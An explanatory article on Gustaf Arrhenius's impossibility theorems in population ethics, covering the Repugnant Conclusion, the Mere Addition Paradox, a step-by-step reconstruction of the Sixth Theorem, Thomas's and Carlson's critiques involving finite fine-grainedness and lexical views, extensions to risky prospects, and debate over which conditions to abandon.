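# Arrhenius's impossibility theorems in population ethics

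## What do Arrhenius's theorems say, and where did they come from?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies choices affecting how many people will ever live and how well their lives will go. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius began proving impossibility theorems in this field in the late 1990s. For each theorem, he lists a few requirements for any acceptable ranking of populations, each hard to deny on its own, and proves that no ranking can meet them all.

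Most discussions of fairness ask how to divide benefits and burdens among a given group of people. We can't take the group as given when judging long-range policies, because they change who will exist and how many. *Précis Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2017) compares two futures. In one, ten billion people per generation have short, hard lives that are barely worth living. In the other, about one billion people per generation have long and very good lives. Most people would probably prefer the smaller population. Finding a general theory that agrees with them and has no equally strange consequence elsewhere has proved surprisingly difficult.

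### Totalism and the Repugnant Conclusion

A population axiology ranks possible populations by how good they are, where the number of people and their welfare may both differ. *Future Generations* (2000), Arrhenius's Uppsala dissertation, deliberately requires only that the relation "at least as good as" be reflexive (every population is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). The relation need not be complete, so there may be pairs of populations where neither is at least as good as the other.

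Welfare means how well a whole life goes for the person living it. A life with welfare above zero is worth living, and one with welfare below zero is not. The theorems hold whether welfare consists in pleasure, satisfied desires, or goods such as friendship and knowledge. Arrhenius also does not assume that welfare is all that matters. He compares populations "other things being equal", so a reader who also cares about liberty or cultural diversity can suppose that the populations are equally good in those respects.

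The simplest population axiology is totalism, on which one population is better than another exactly when its total welfare is greater. Suppose ten billion people all have excellent lives at welfare level 100, for a total of 1,000 billion. A population of 1,001 billion people with barely good lives at level 1 has a slightly larger total, so it is better under totalism. For any given number of excellent lives, some larger number of barely good lives has a greater total.

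In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of barely good lives is better. Henry Sidgwick had noticed in the nineteenth century that utilitarians should want the population to grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. A barely good life can be drab throughout, but it can also be very short, or have ecstasies that only just outweigh its agonies.

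Parfit rejected totalism and hoped someone would find a satisfactory replacement, which he called Theory X. In *Population axiology*, her survey of the field, Greaves reviews the main candidates: ranking by average welfare, giving less value to extra people as numbers grow, counting only welfare above some threshold, and several theories that count only some of the people who might exist. She finds a serious objection to each.

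### The Mere Addition Paradox

Parfit himself supplied the first evidence that the search might fail. His Mere Addition Paradox starts with a population of excellent lives. We then add many people whose lives are much poorer but still worth living, and leave everyone else as they were. This doesn't seem to make things worse, since the newcomers' lives are worth living and they harm nobody. Next, we compare this mixed population with one of the same size in which everyone is equally well off, at a level somewhat above the newcomers'. The change to equality looks like an improvement, because it removes the inequality and the poor majority gains more than the rich minority loses. Together, these steps imply that a large population of modest lives is not worse than the original population of excellent ones, though most people were sure that it was worse.

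Yew-Kwang Ng (1989) turned the puzzle into a short informal proof from two principles. Under the Mere Addition Principle, adding lives worth living without affecting anyone else does not make a population worse. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism is that a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. Together, the two principles imply the Repugnant Conclusion. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson published a formal proof of a similar result in 1991.

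The weak point of these arguments is the Mere Addition Principle. Ng suggested that people who cannot accept the Repugnant Conclusion should reject this principle, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson agreed. Arrhenius (2000) reports in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* that Parfit also had doubts about it, at least where the added people are much worse off than the rest. A critic could therefore treat the paradox as a refutation of one dubious principle. Arrhenius set out to rebuild the paradox from premises that such a critic would find harder to reject.

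### The Second Theorem, step by step

The Second Theorem is the easiest example to follow. It uses three adequacy conditions, which are requirements that any acceptable population axiology is supposed to meet.

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, one of them is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is the better population.
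- Dominance Addition: adding people with lives worth living, while also making everybody already there better off, does not make a population worse.
- Inequality Aversion: take any three welfare levels (high, middle and low) and any number of people at the high level. For some number of people at the low level, it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups were at the middle level.

Dominance Addition is a weaker condition than Mere Addition, because the original people gain from the change. Inequality Aversion is also weaker than Ng's egalitarian premise. It involves no averages, and the number of badly off people who benefit can be as large as one likes.

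Start with ten people at level 100.

1. Raise the ten to level 101 and add 1,990 people at level 1. By Dominance Addition, this mixture is at least as good as the original ten.
2. Put all 2,000 people at level 2. Ten people fall from 101 to 2, and 1,990 rise from 1 to 2. By Inequality Aversion, the equal population is at least as good as the mixture.
3. Raise all 2,000 from level 2 to level 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is better.

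By transitivity, a population of 2,000 people at level 3 is better than one of ten people at level 100. The same steps work for ten billion people or any other number, and they lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

The figure 1,990 is only an illustration. Inequality Aversion says that some number is large enough, but not which. A totalist would accept 990, since each of the ten loses 99 units and each of the others gains one. Someone who gives little weight to tiny gains might require ten million. The proof works with either number, and to block it at this step, someone would have to claim that no number of people at level 1 is enough.

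There is also a wrinkle in step 1. In a note of 2016 that rebuilds all six proofs in a shorter notation, Teruji Thomas, *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, reads Dominance Addition as the claim that the enlarged population is at least as good as the old one. Arrhenius usually claims only that it is not worse. The two readings come apart if some populations are incomparable, and on the weaker one the proof establishes a little less, namely that ten people at level 100 are *not at least as good as* 2,000 at level 3. (If they were, they would also be better than 2,000 at level 2, and therefore better than the mixture, which Dominance Addition rules out.)

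That allows for neither population being at least as good as the other. It still conflicts with Arrhenius's Quality Condition, which excludes the Repugnant Conclusion by requiring that at least one perfectly equal population of excellent lives be at least as good as any population of barely good lives.

### How the series developed

By 1998, Arrhenius had an impossibility theorem that did not use the Mere Addition Principle. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, named two of its assumptions as drawbacks and gave a new theorem that needs neither. The first is that one can measure how much better one life is than another, which the earlier theorem required because one of its conditions compared average welfare. James Griffin had already proposed denying this assumption as a way out of Parfit's paradox. The second is that any two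 populations differing only in welfare and size are comparable.

Its five conditions are close to those of the later Third Theorem, and Arrhenius pairs each with a theory meant to violate that condition alone. Totalism, for instance, fails only the condition against repugnant additions. Maximax, which ranks populations by their best-off member, fails only the egalitarian condition. A theory on which all populations are equally good fails only Egalitarian Dominance. Arrhenius leaves most of the checking to the reader, but if he is right about these cases, none of the five conditions is redundant.

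The order of publication is a little misleading here. The paper of 2000 in the journal *Economics and Philosophy* still relies on average welfare and complete comparability, and Arrhenius grants in it that the proof fails without the latter. Its theorem sets three conditions against three unwelcome conclusions. The conditions are:

- the Dominance Principle: of two populations of the same size, one is better if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other;
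- the Addition Principle: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add a greater number who are worse off still;
- the Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle: for some number of people, adding that many excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding equally many people with barely good lives.

Any complete ranking of populations by welfare that meets all three conditions implies at least one of the Repugnant Conclusion, the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion is that a population whose members are equally well off can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. The Sadistic Conclusion is that it can be better to add lives not worth living than lives worth living.

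The numbered series began in Arrhenius's doctoral work. He wrote two dissertations, *Population axiology* (2000) at Toronto and *Future Generations* at Uppsala, and had defended an earlier version of part of the Uppsala text at Toronto. The Uppsala dissertation contains the first four theorems, ordered by how plausible Arrhenius finds their premises. It also contains a "fifth" and a "sixth", but these concern which actions are wrong and are different from the Fifth and Sixth Theorems he published later.

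The First Theorem needs only Egalitarian Dominance and Quantity, the condition that a slight drop in everyone's welfare can always be compensated for by a large enough increase in numbers. Ninety-eight slight drops take welfare from level 100 to level 2, and one application of Egalitarian Dominance then completes the argument. The obvious reply for someone who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to deny that Quantity holds at every step. The Second Theorem does not use Quantity, but it does use Dominance Addition, which is still related to Mere Addition, and anyone who thinks that extra good lives can make a population worse may doubt that condition too.

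For the Third Theorem, Arrhenius therefore replaced Dominance Addition with Non-Sadism, which says that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding any number of lives not worth living. Non-Sadism is compatible with the view that both additions are bad. He combined it with Non-Extreme Priority, which says that sparing one person a slightly bad life cannot outweigh excellent lives for arbitrarily many others.

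Thomas's version of the proof, with invented numbers, starts with 1,001 people at level 3 and ten at level 100. By Non-Extreme Priority, it is at least as good if 1,000 of the people at level 3 rise to level 100 while one falls to −1, supposing that 1,000 is enough. By Non-Sadism, it is at least as good to replace the person at −1 with 200,000 people at level 1. By Inequality Aversion, if 200,000 is enough, it is at least as good for all 201,010 people to be at level 2, and by Egalitarian Dominance it is better still for them all to be at level 3. The first and last populations both include 1,001 people at level 3, so adding 200,009 people at level 3 to that group is better than adding ten people at level 100. Thomas calls this Repugnant Addition because the repugnant comparison is between two additions to the same background population.

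Some theorists objected even to Non-Sadism. In the Fourth Theorem, Arrhenius weakened it to require only that, for some large number of terrible lives, adding them is never better than adding lives worth living. To compensate, he replaced Inequality Aversion with Non-Elitism and Non-Extreme Priority with General Non-Extreme Priority. He acknowledges that both replacements are logically stronger, though he considers them at least as convincing. At each stage of the series he removed the premise that critics had attacked, but sometimes he had to strengthen one they had not attacked, so the premises do not become steadily weaker.

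The first two theorems pose no problem for philosophers who accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and John Mackie, Richard Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg had all argued for accepting it. In *The very repugnant conclusion* (2003), Arrhenius then replaced it with a worse conclusion, in which a population of excellent lives ranks below one made up of tormented lives and barely good lives. Someone might accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still balk at this one, because suffering seems to weigh more than happiness.

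However, the resulting Fifth Theorem brought back Dominance Addition, a premise Arrhenius calls controversial in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011). The Sixth Theorem comes from *One more axiological impossibility theorem* (2009) and was revised in the 2011 chapter. It combines the stronger target of the Fifth with the premises of the Fourth. To the best of Arrhenius's knowledge, no other theorem in the literature had conditions as weak and as compelling.

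The table follows Thomas, who states each theorem as showing that a set of conditions implies an unwelcome conclusion. Arrhenius states the same results by adding the denial of that conclusion as another condition and showing that the conditions are inconsistent. All six theorems use Egalitarian Dominance.

| Theorem | Year | Other conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000 | Quantity | Repugnant Conclusion |
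| Second | 2000 | Dominance Addition, Inequality Aversion | Repugnant Conclusion |
| Third | 2000 | Non-Sadism, Inequality Aversion, Non-Extreme Priority | Repugnant Addition |
| Fourth | 2000 | Weak Non-Sadism, Non-Elitism, General Non-Extreme Priority | Repugnant Addition |
| Fifth | 2003 | Dominance Addition, General Non-Elitism, General Non-Extreme Priority | Very Repugnant Conclusion |
| Sixth | 2009 | Weak Non-Sadism, Non-Elitism, General Non-Extreme Priority | a form of Very Repugnant Addition |

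As Greaves points out, every impossibility theorem in the literature includes a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or a close relative of it, and totalism satisfies all the other conditions.

### The comparison with Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known impossibility theorem about social rankings, which says that no rule for combining individuals' rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for society can meet a few modest conditions. The result arises even with a fixed set of people, and it depends on how little information the rule may use. Without comparisons of welfare between people, a rule cannot reflect that a change harms Anna more than it benefits Ben. Measuring each person's welfare more finely does not remove this limit. The standard remedy is to allow comparisons between people, so that a rule can, for example, add up gains and losses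 or give priority to the worst off.

This remedy does not work against Arrhenius's theorems, because they already assume that welfare can be compared between people. Egalitarian Dominance would be meaningless if one person could not be better off than another. The conditions conflict even if everyone's welfare is fully comparable and sums and ratios of welfare make sense. The proof of the Second Theorem uses only the order of the welfare levels 1, 2, 3, 100 and 101 and the fact that they are all above zero. Further information about welfare would not change these facts, so it cannot undo the proof.

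A critic could instead deny that welfare can be compared between people at all. Arrhenius's conditions would then no longer apply, but a great many populations would be incomparable. As Arrhenius observes, the critic would also face Arrow's impossibility problem, even when the number of people is fixed.

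## How is the Sixth Impossibility Theorem proved, and is the proof sound?

The Sixth Theorem uses five conditions. Neither Dominance Addition nor a plain ban on the Repugnant Conclusion is among them. In the 2011 chapter Arrhenius states each condition informally and then in symbols. Informally, and with other things equal throughout, they are:

- Egalitarian Dominance, as before: a perfectly equal population is better than one of the same size whose members are all worse off.
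- General Non-Extreme Priority: for some number of people, giving that many people excellent lives instead of barely good ones is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off.
- Non-Elitism: if one person falls slightly, it is enough compensation to lift some number of worse-off people to the level that this person falls to.
- Weak Non-Sadism: for some number of tormented lives, adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding those tormented lives.
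- Weak Quality Addition: whoever already exists, there are some number of excellent lives and some number of tormented lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the tormented ones plus any number of barely good lives.

Few principles in ethics are safer than Egalitarian Dominance. General Non-Extreme Priority implies that a slight benefit to one person, such as the pleasure of a gram of chocolate in Thomas's illustration, does not outweigh the difference between a drab life and a wonderful one for a large enough number of other people. It applies at every welfare level, and some people object to it when the one person is in torment. The philosopher Simon Knutsson considers it immoral to make good lives better if someone else must suffer for it, so the theorems do not trouble him.

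Non-Elitism is much weaker than a preference for equality. The better-off person loses only a little, and the gainers can be as numerous as anyone likes. Anyone who rejects it must hold that a slight gain for one well-off person can matter more than any number of gains for people who are worse off. Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition both let us pick the most terrible lives imaginable, and as many of them as we need. Totalism violates Weak Quality Addition, because enough barely good lives can outweigh any amount of accompanying torment and still give a higher total than the excellent lives.

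The exact versions do not use the words "excellent", "barely good" and "tormented". Weak Quality Addition, for example, needs only two ranges of positive welfare, one that starts at the lowest positive level and another anywhere above it. One therefore can't escape the theorem by pointing out that the boundary of excellence is vague. Arrhenius also replaces "slightly" with "one level up", and the main objection to the theorem concerns this replacement.

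### How slight steps add up

General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism each concern a single slight step, and the first half of the proof combines many such steps into one large trade-off. Let excellent lives have welfare level 100, tormented lives −100, and barely good lives 1, 2 and 3.

We can illustrate the method with twenty people at level 100, assuming that under Non-Elitism one gainer is always enough to compensate for one loser. We lower the twenty to level 99 one at a time, and each time raise one person from level 1 to 99. There are now forty people at 99. We lower them to 98 in the same way, raising forty more people from level 1, and there are eighty. The group doubles at each of the 98 steps down to level 2, so we need about 6 × 10³⁰ people at level 1 to begin with. A totalist would need only 1,960, but the proof requires only that the number be finite. The same method works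 for any number of excellent lives. It yields the Inequality Aversion condition of the Second Theorem, now derived from a condition that looks weaker and extended to cases where other people exist as well.

The proof applies General Non-Extreme Priority to torment in a similar way. It takes 103 slight steps to lift one person from −100 to level 3. At each step, giving some number of people excellent lives instead of barely good ones would be at least as good as the slight improvement. If ten people were enough at each step, 1,030 would be enough for all 103 steps. So, for some number of people, an outcome where they all have excellent lives and one other person is tormented is at least as good as one where everybody has a barely good life. Repeating the argument gives the same result for any number of tormented people.

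The next lemma combines this result with Weak Quality Addition. Suppose that eleven people at level 3 exist in any case, and that we could add ten excellent lives. Suppose also that adding four excellent lives is at least as good as adding two tormented lives plus any number of barely good ones, and that six excellent lives are enough to compensate for two tormented ones.

1. Replace four of the ten excellent lives with two tormented lives and 1,101 lives at level 3. By Weak Quality Addition, the population before this change was at least as good.
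2. Put the other six excellent lives and the two tormented lives at level 3. By the result about torment, the population before this change was at least as good.

Adding ten excellent lives is therefore at least as good as adding 1,109 or more lives at level 3. The conditions thus imply a principle closely related to the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion, although this principle is not itself one of the conditions.

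### Five populations in a circle

The rest of the proof compares five populations. The sizes are again only illustrative.

| Population | Excellent | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 | Tormented | People in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 20 | – | – | – | 1 | 21 |
| P2 | 10 | 11 | – | – | – | 21 |
| P3 | – | 1,120 | – | – | – | 1,120 |
| P4 | – | – | 1,020 | 100 | – | 1,120 |
| P5 | 20 | – | – | 1,100 | – | 1,120 |

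- P1 is at least as good as P2. Ten excellent lives are common to both. In P1, ten more people have excellent lives and one is tormented, while in P2 these eleven are all at level 3. This is the large trade-off that follows from General Non-Extreme Priority.
- P2 is at least as good as P3. Both contain eleven people at level 3, and P2 adds ten excellent lives where P3 adds 1,109 more at level 3. This is the derived quality condition.
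- P3 is better than P4, by Egalitarian Dominance.
- P4 is at least as good as P5. Setting aside the 100 people at level 1 in both, P5 has 20 excellent lives and 1,000 at level 1, and P4 has all 1,020 at level 2. This is the large trade-off that follows from Non-Elitism.
- P5 is at least as good as P1, by Weak Non-Sadism. To the same 20 excellent lives, P5 adds 1,100 people whose lives are worth living and P1 adds one who is tormented.

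P4 is at least as good as P5, P5 is at least as good as P1, P1 is at least as good as P2, and P2 is at least as good as P3. By transitivity, P4 is at least as good as P3. But P3 is better than P4, so no ranking can meet all five conditions.

The order in which we choose the sizes is important. Weak Non-Sadism fixes the one tormented life. Priority then fixes the ten people whose excellent lives compensate for it, which settles the background of eleven people at level 3. Only then does the quality condition supply its ten excellent lives, and Non-Elitism the 1,000 people at level 1. No later choice disturbs an earlier one. (The extra 100 people at level 1 are padding, which the general proof sometimes needs because the derived quality condition covers only additions above a minimum size.)

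### The mistake in Lemma 1.3

Thomas reported in his 2016 note that Arrhenius's proof contains a mistake. In his Oxford thesis, *Topics in Population Ethics* (2016), he traces it to Lemma 1.3, which derives the quality condition. The mistake occurs at line 12 of that lemma in the 2011 chapter.

In the example, Arrhenius starts with a background of eleven people and applies Weak Quality Addition to get some number of tormented lives for that background, say two. He then works out that six excellent lives compensate for those two. But at line 12 he applies Weak Quality Addition with the six already in place, so the background is now seventeen people. As he states the condition, the number of tormented lives, and how bad they are, may depend on the background. For seventeen people, the condition might yield three tormented lives. Compensating for three might take nine excellent lives, which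 would make the background twenty. For twenty people the condition might yield four tormented lives, and nothing guarantees that this process ever stops.

The proof can be repaired by choosing the number of very bad lives before the background population. Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* states Weak Quality Addition this way. It requires that there be some number of very bad lives such that, whatever the background, some number of excellent lives is at least as good an addition as those very bad lives plus any number of barely good ones. The number of very bad lives then stays at two when the background grows, so the number of excellent lives stays at six. Thomas proves the theorem for a condition of this kind. He does not produce a ranking that meets Arrhenius's original five conditions, so the original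 statement is unproved but not refuted.

The mistake in the proof weakens the theorem very little. The repaired condition is logically stronger, but it is hard to find anyone who would accept the old version and reject the new one. Such a person would have to think that for any fixed amount of torment, there is some background population against which enough barely good lives make up for it, but no number could make up for some greater amount. The choice does not affect the people in the background, and on any view that ignores unaffected people when comparing two additions, the two versions are equivalent, because tormented lives that meet the condition for one background meet it for all. Thomas finds the conclusion of the corrected proof "not much less 'repugnant'" than the one Arrhenius wanted, and Thornley still finds the stronger condition compelling.

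### Is there always a finite number of slight steps?

A more serious worry is that the lemmas assume what the later literature calls finite fine-grainedness, which means that a finite number of slight steps leads from any welfare level to any other. They relied on this to go from level 100 to level 2 in 98 steps and from −100 to 3 in 103.

In 2011, Arrhenius assumed what he called Discreteness, that only finitely many welfare levels lie between any two. This let him number the levels and treat "slightly better off" as "one level up". He contrasted it with Denseness, on which there is always another level between any two. He thought Denseness improbable because it would require infinitely fine distinctions between how well lives go. He also argued that the theorem doesn't depend on whether welfare is discrete or dense. If it is dense, we can select a discrete set of levels as fine-grained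 as we like. A ranking of all populations must also rank those whose members are all at the selected levels, and the theorem shows that it can't do so satisfactorily.

Carlson (2015) pointed out in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* that these are not the only possibilities. Suppose we describe each welfare level by a pair of whole numbers, and compare the second numbers only when the first are equal. Every level then has a next one up, as (1, 2) is for (1, 1). But infinitely many levels lie between (1, 1) and (2, 1), so no finite number of single steps leads from one to the other. The argument against infinitely fine distinctions does not exclude this structure. The fallback argument also fails. If we use pairs of real numbers instead, the levels are dense, but any discrete selection from them still has a large jump somewhere.

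Such structures allow lexical views, on which some differences in welfare outweigh any number of lesser ones. Thomas reached the same objection independently and published it in *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018). In his example, two things make life good, love and money, and a little love is worth more than any amount of money. Let an excellent life be (1, 0), a tormented life (−1, 0), and the barely good levels (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3). A difference is slight only if the first numbers are equal. The view Thornley calls Lexical Totalism compares populations by the sum of the first numbers and uses the sum of the second numbers only to break ties.

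This view meets all five conditions, including the repaired one. Egalitarian Dominance and Weak Non-Sadism hold because the view still prefers more welfare to less. Weak Quality Addition holds because excellent lives raise the first sum, tormented lives lower it, and barely good lives don't change it. One excellent life is enough to satisfy General Non-Extreme Priority, since the slight benefit on the other side changes only the second sum. Non-Elitism holds because the loser gives up only some of the lesser good, and enough gainers will always receive more than that in total.

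The proof breaks down when it tries to repeat the steps. Non-Elitism can take a life from (1, 0) to (1, −1), (1, −2) and so on for ever, without once reaching a barely good level. Applied to the five populations, Lexical Totalism gives these sums:

| Population | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| P5 | 20 | 1,100 |
| P1 | 19 | 0 |
| P2 | 10 | 33 |
| P3 | 0 | 3,360 |
| P4 | 0 | 2,140 |

This is a consistent ranking from best to worst. It contradicts only one of the five comparisons in the circle, that P4 is at least as good as P5. Carlson shows that the view also meets the conditions of the First, Fourth and Fifth Theorems. It violates Inequality Aversion, which the Second and Third Theorems use, but much of that condition's appeal came from its derivation from Non-Elitism, and that derivation requires finite fine-grainedness.

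The best-known case for thinking that welfare has this structure is Roger Crisp's story of a soul who must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster with mild, constant pleasure, which can last as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, by the same amount each time, but that it never becomes as good as Haydn's. These two judgements do not by themselves contradict finite fine-grainedness, because some other series of slight improvements might turn the oyster's life into one like Haydn's. A defender of lexical views has to add that the improvements that matter, such as gaining a capacity for love, don't come in slight increments.

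There is a good argument against that addition. Love, autonomy and meaning all seem to come in degrees, and a slight difference in any of them seems to make only a slight difference to how well a life goes. The length of a life raises the same problem. *Population ethics under risk* (Arrhenius and Stefánsson 2023) includes the loss of a minute or two of life among its examples of slight differences. An excellent life of eighty years contains about 42 million minutes. If we remove them one by one, the lexical view implies that the loss of at least one minute makes a difference that no amount of lesser goods could match.

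Thornley collects some replies. One is that perhaps it matters only whether a life is meaningful, not how meaningful it is. "Meaningful" is then a vague word, but so are many words in sound moral principles. Carlson suggests that an excellent life needs all or most of a list of goods (knowledge, friendship, freedom and so on), so any route from an impoverished life to an excellent one must at some point add a new kind of good. *Theravāda Buddhism, Finite Fine-grainedness, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2025) argues that Theravāda Buddhists will deny finite fine-grainedness too. None of this refutes the assumption, and the 42 million minutes are hard to explain away. But the Sixth Theorem is false without finite fine-grainedness, which is a claim about what makes lives go well and lacks the immediate appeal of the five conditions.

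### The theorem under risk

In practice, we choose between risky prospects, each of which gives several possible populations some chance of coming about. Arrhenius's conditions apply to rankings of populations, not of prospects, so one might hope to avoid the impossibility by introducing risk, much as some games have an equilibrium only if the players may randomise.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson show that the impossibility also holds for risky prospects, given one more principle: if one prospect turns out at least as well as another however chance falls, and better in at least one case, it is the better prospect. Suppose we toss a coin. On heads, the same population comes about whatever we choose, and on tails we get P1, P2, P3, P4 or P5, depending on our choice. The principle then ranks the five prospects exactly as the conditions rank the five populations, so the ranking is again circular.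 The same method extends any impossibility theorem to risky prospects, but the extended theorem keeps the original's assumptions, so a lexical view avoids this result too.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson find that risk also creates new problems for familiar theories. Suppose totalists rank prospects by expected total welfare, and compare ten billion excellent lives for certain with a gamble. The gamble has a 99.9% chance of a million tormented lives and nobody else, and a 0.1% chance of twenty trillion excellent lives. Its expected total is almost twice as high, so totalists must prefer it. Ranking by average welfare, or by welfare above some critical level, has similar implications if there is no limit to how good a life can be. They acknowledge that this is a general feature of maximising the expected amount of something unbounded. Only a ceiling on the value of populations would prevent it,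 and they are sceptical of such ceilings.

Thornley's theorem does not assume finite fine-grainedness. He replaces the slight drop in one person's welfare with a slight increase in the *risk* of a drop, and the drop itself may be large. Under Risky Non-Elitism, there is some fixed increase in one person's risk of falling to the next level down that gains to enough worse-off people would always compensate for. Risky General Non-Extreme Priority changes the priority condition in the same way. The increase can be as small as we like, provided that some whole number of such increases adds up to certainty.

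If the increase in probability is one in a million, and gains to ten people compensate for it, then after a million applications of the condition the person is certain to fall and ten million people have gained. By transitivity, the result is at least as good as the starting point. This is Non-Elitism again, but for a drop of any size, including the drop from Haydn's life to the oyster's. It holds even if welfare has gaps that no series of slight steps can cross, because probability has no such gaps. The rest of the proof then works as before.

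A lexical totalist who ranks prospects by their expected sums must reject Risky Non-Elitism, because on this view no amount of mild pleasure for others could justify raising one person's risk of losing the higher goods, even by 10⁻¹⁰⁰. To show how small that is, Thornley imagines a coin with this chance of landing heads. If someone had tossed it a million times per millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be below 10⁻⁷³. People accept far greater risks of losing everything when they drive to a restaurant.

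The lexical totalist can reply that a million negligible risks together make a loss certain, and that anyone who rejects the whole trade must reject it at some step. This reply is consistent, and Lexical Totalism remains a counterexample to the original theorem about populations. But applied to decisions, Lexical Totalism would require us to give up any number of small pleasures to spare one person a risk too small to detect.

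## Which of the conditions could be given up?

Arrhenius concludes from the Sixth Theorem that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. He adds that if a moral theory has to be consistent to be justified, perhaps no moral theory can be justified. Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, notes that Arrhenius raises this as a threat without endorsing it. The sceptic argues that people have examined these conditions as carefully as anyone examines a moral belief, so finding that they conflict is like finding that 1 + 1 = 2 contradicts 2 + 2 = 4. If we are still wrong about them, we have little reason to trust the rest of our moral beliefs.

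Moberger replies with the example of a lottery that has a trillion tickets and one winner. It is extremely plausible that any given ticket will lose, though they can't all lose, and nobody concludes that we are bad at judging lottery tickets. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the theorem has just seven premises: the five conditions, transitivity and finite fine-grainedness. Since they can't all be true, our confidence in them should average no more than six-sevenths, or about 86%. But Moberger also points out that if one belief in an inconsistent set is less compelling than the others and rests on different considerations, we may be able to drop it and go on trusting the rest. Philosophers have proposed several candidates for the belief to drop.

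### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Totalism violates only the conditions that rule out the Repugnant Conclusion or its relatives, so the simplest reply is to accept that conclusion, as Tännsjö and Huemer do. Their main argument, according to *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears 2022), is that barely good lives are still good, and a theory of value should count them as such. Tännsjö also distrusts the intuition against the conclusion, because people have no reliable feel for very large numbers.

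*Population Ethics*, an introductory article on a website about utilitarianism, adds two more reasons for distrust. Parfit's picture of a barely good life, containing only muzak and potatoes, may describe a life that isn't worth living. We may also imagine ourselves as members of the two populations and favour the one we would rather join. These warnings are fair, but the one about large numbers applies to the other conditions too. Non-Elitism relies on unlimited numbers of gainers, and the illustration of its repeated use needed 6 × 10³⁰ people.

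Budolfson and Spears argue that no plausible theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion anyway. Philosophers usually compare populations that exist alone, but in practice we add people to a world that already contains others. Suppose that 1,000 people exist at level −10. Adding ten lives at level 100 raises the average to about −8.9, and adding 900 lives at level 1 raises it to about −4.8. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare, therefore favours adding the barely good lives. Totalism favours adding the excellent ones, since they add 1,000 units and the others add 900. Budolfson and Spears prove that, for any number of excellent lives, a wide family of theories favours adding some number of barely good lives instead, given a suitable existing population.

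Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, find a similar problem for views on which each extra person adds less value as the population grows. They assume that humanity has a long and prosperous future, and that adding someone as well off as a professor in a rich country today doesn't make the world worse. Under these assumptions, any such view implies many particular instances of the Repugnant Conclusion, though not the general claim.

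So average and variable-value views are poor ways to avoid repugnant conclusions. But this doesn't mean that everyone must accept Parfit's original conclusion, in which only the people being compared exist. The verdict in the example above depends on the existence of other people who are miserable. Budolfson and Spears also suggest that any large trade-off of quality for quantity may count as repugnant in the relevant sense. Hardly any theory avoids repugnance defined so broadly, but people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion don't usually object to every such trade-off.

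In 2021, twenty-nine philosophers and economists, including Tännsjö, Ng, Spears, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, took a more modest position in a joint paper in the journal *Utilitas*. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* states that avoiding the conclusion "is not a necessary condition for a minimally adequate" approach to population ethics. One can agree with this and still think the conclusion false.

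### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to avoid the Sixth Theorem, because Weak Quality Addition also forbids a worse conclusion, that tormented lives together with enough barely good ones can be better than a population of excellent lives. Totalism implies this worse conclusion. A million lives at level 100 have a total welfare of 100 million. A million lives at −100 have a total of −100 million, but adding more than 200 million lives at level 1 raises that total above 100 million, so totalism ranks the mixed population higher. With a billion lives at −100, just over 100.1 billion lives at level 1 would be enough.

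Accepting the first conclusion while rejecting this one is harder than it sounds. Suppose some vast population at level 1 is better than a million excellent lives, and we then make two changes to the vast population.

1. A million people fall from level 1 to −100, and a much larger number rise from 1 to 100. Repeated use of General Non-Extreme Priority makes this at least as good.
2. Those at 100 fall to level 2, and a still larger number rise from 1 to 2. Repeated use of Non-Elitism makes this at least as good again.

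The resulting population has a million tormented lives and the rest barely good, yet it is still better than the excellent one. Anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion but not the Very Repugnant Conclusion must therefore reject General Non-Extreme Priority, Non-Elitism or finite fine-grainedness.

### Accepting the Sadistic Conclusion

Critical-level views avoid both repugnant conclusions by counting a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive level. Suppose the level is 5. A life at −10 then makes the world worse by 15, and a hundred lives at level 1 make it worse by 400. The view therefore implies that adding one person whose life is not worth living is better than adding a hundred people whose lives are worth living.

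Weak Non-Sadism allows some cases in which adding terrible lives is better than adding good ones, but it requires that some number of terrible lives be at least as bad an addition as any number of good ones. A view with a positive critical level violates this requirement, because adding enough good lives below that level is worse than adding any given number of terrible lives. If the critical level is 5, adding a million lives at −100 makes the world worse by 105 million units, but adding 27 million lives at level 1 makes it worse by 108 million.

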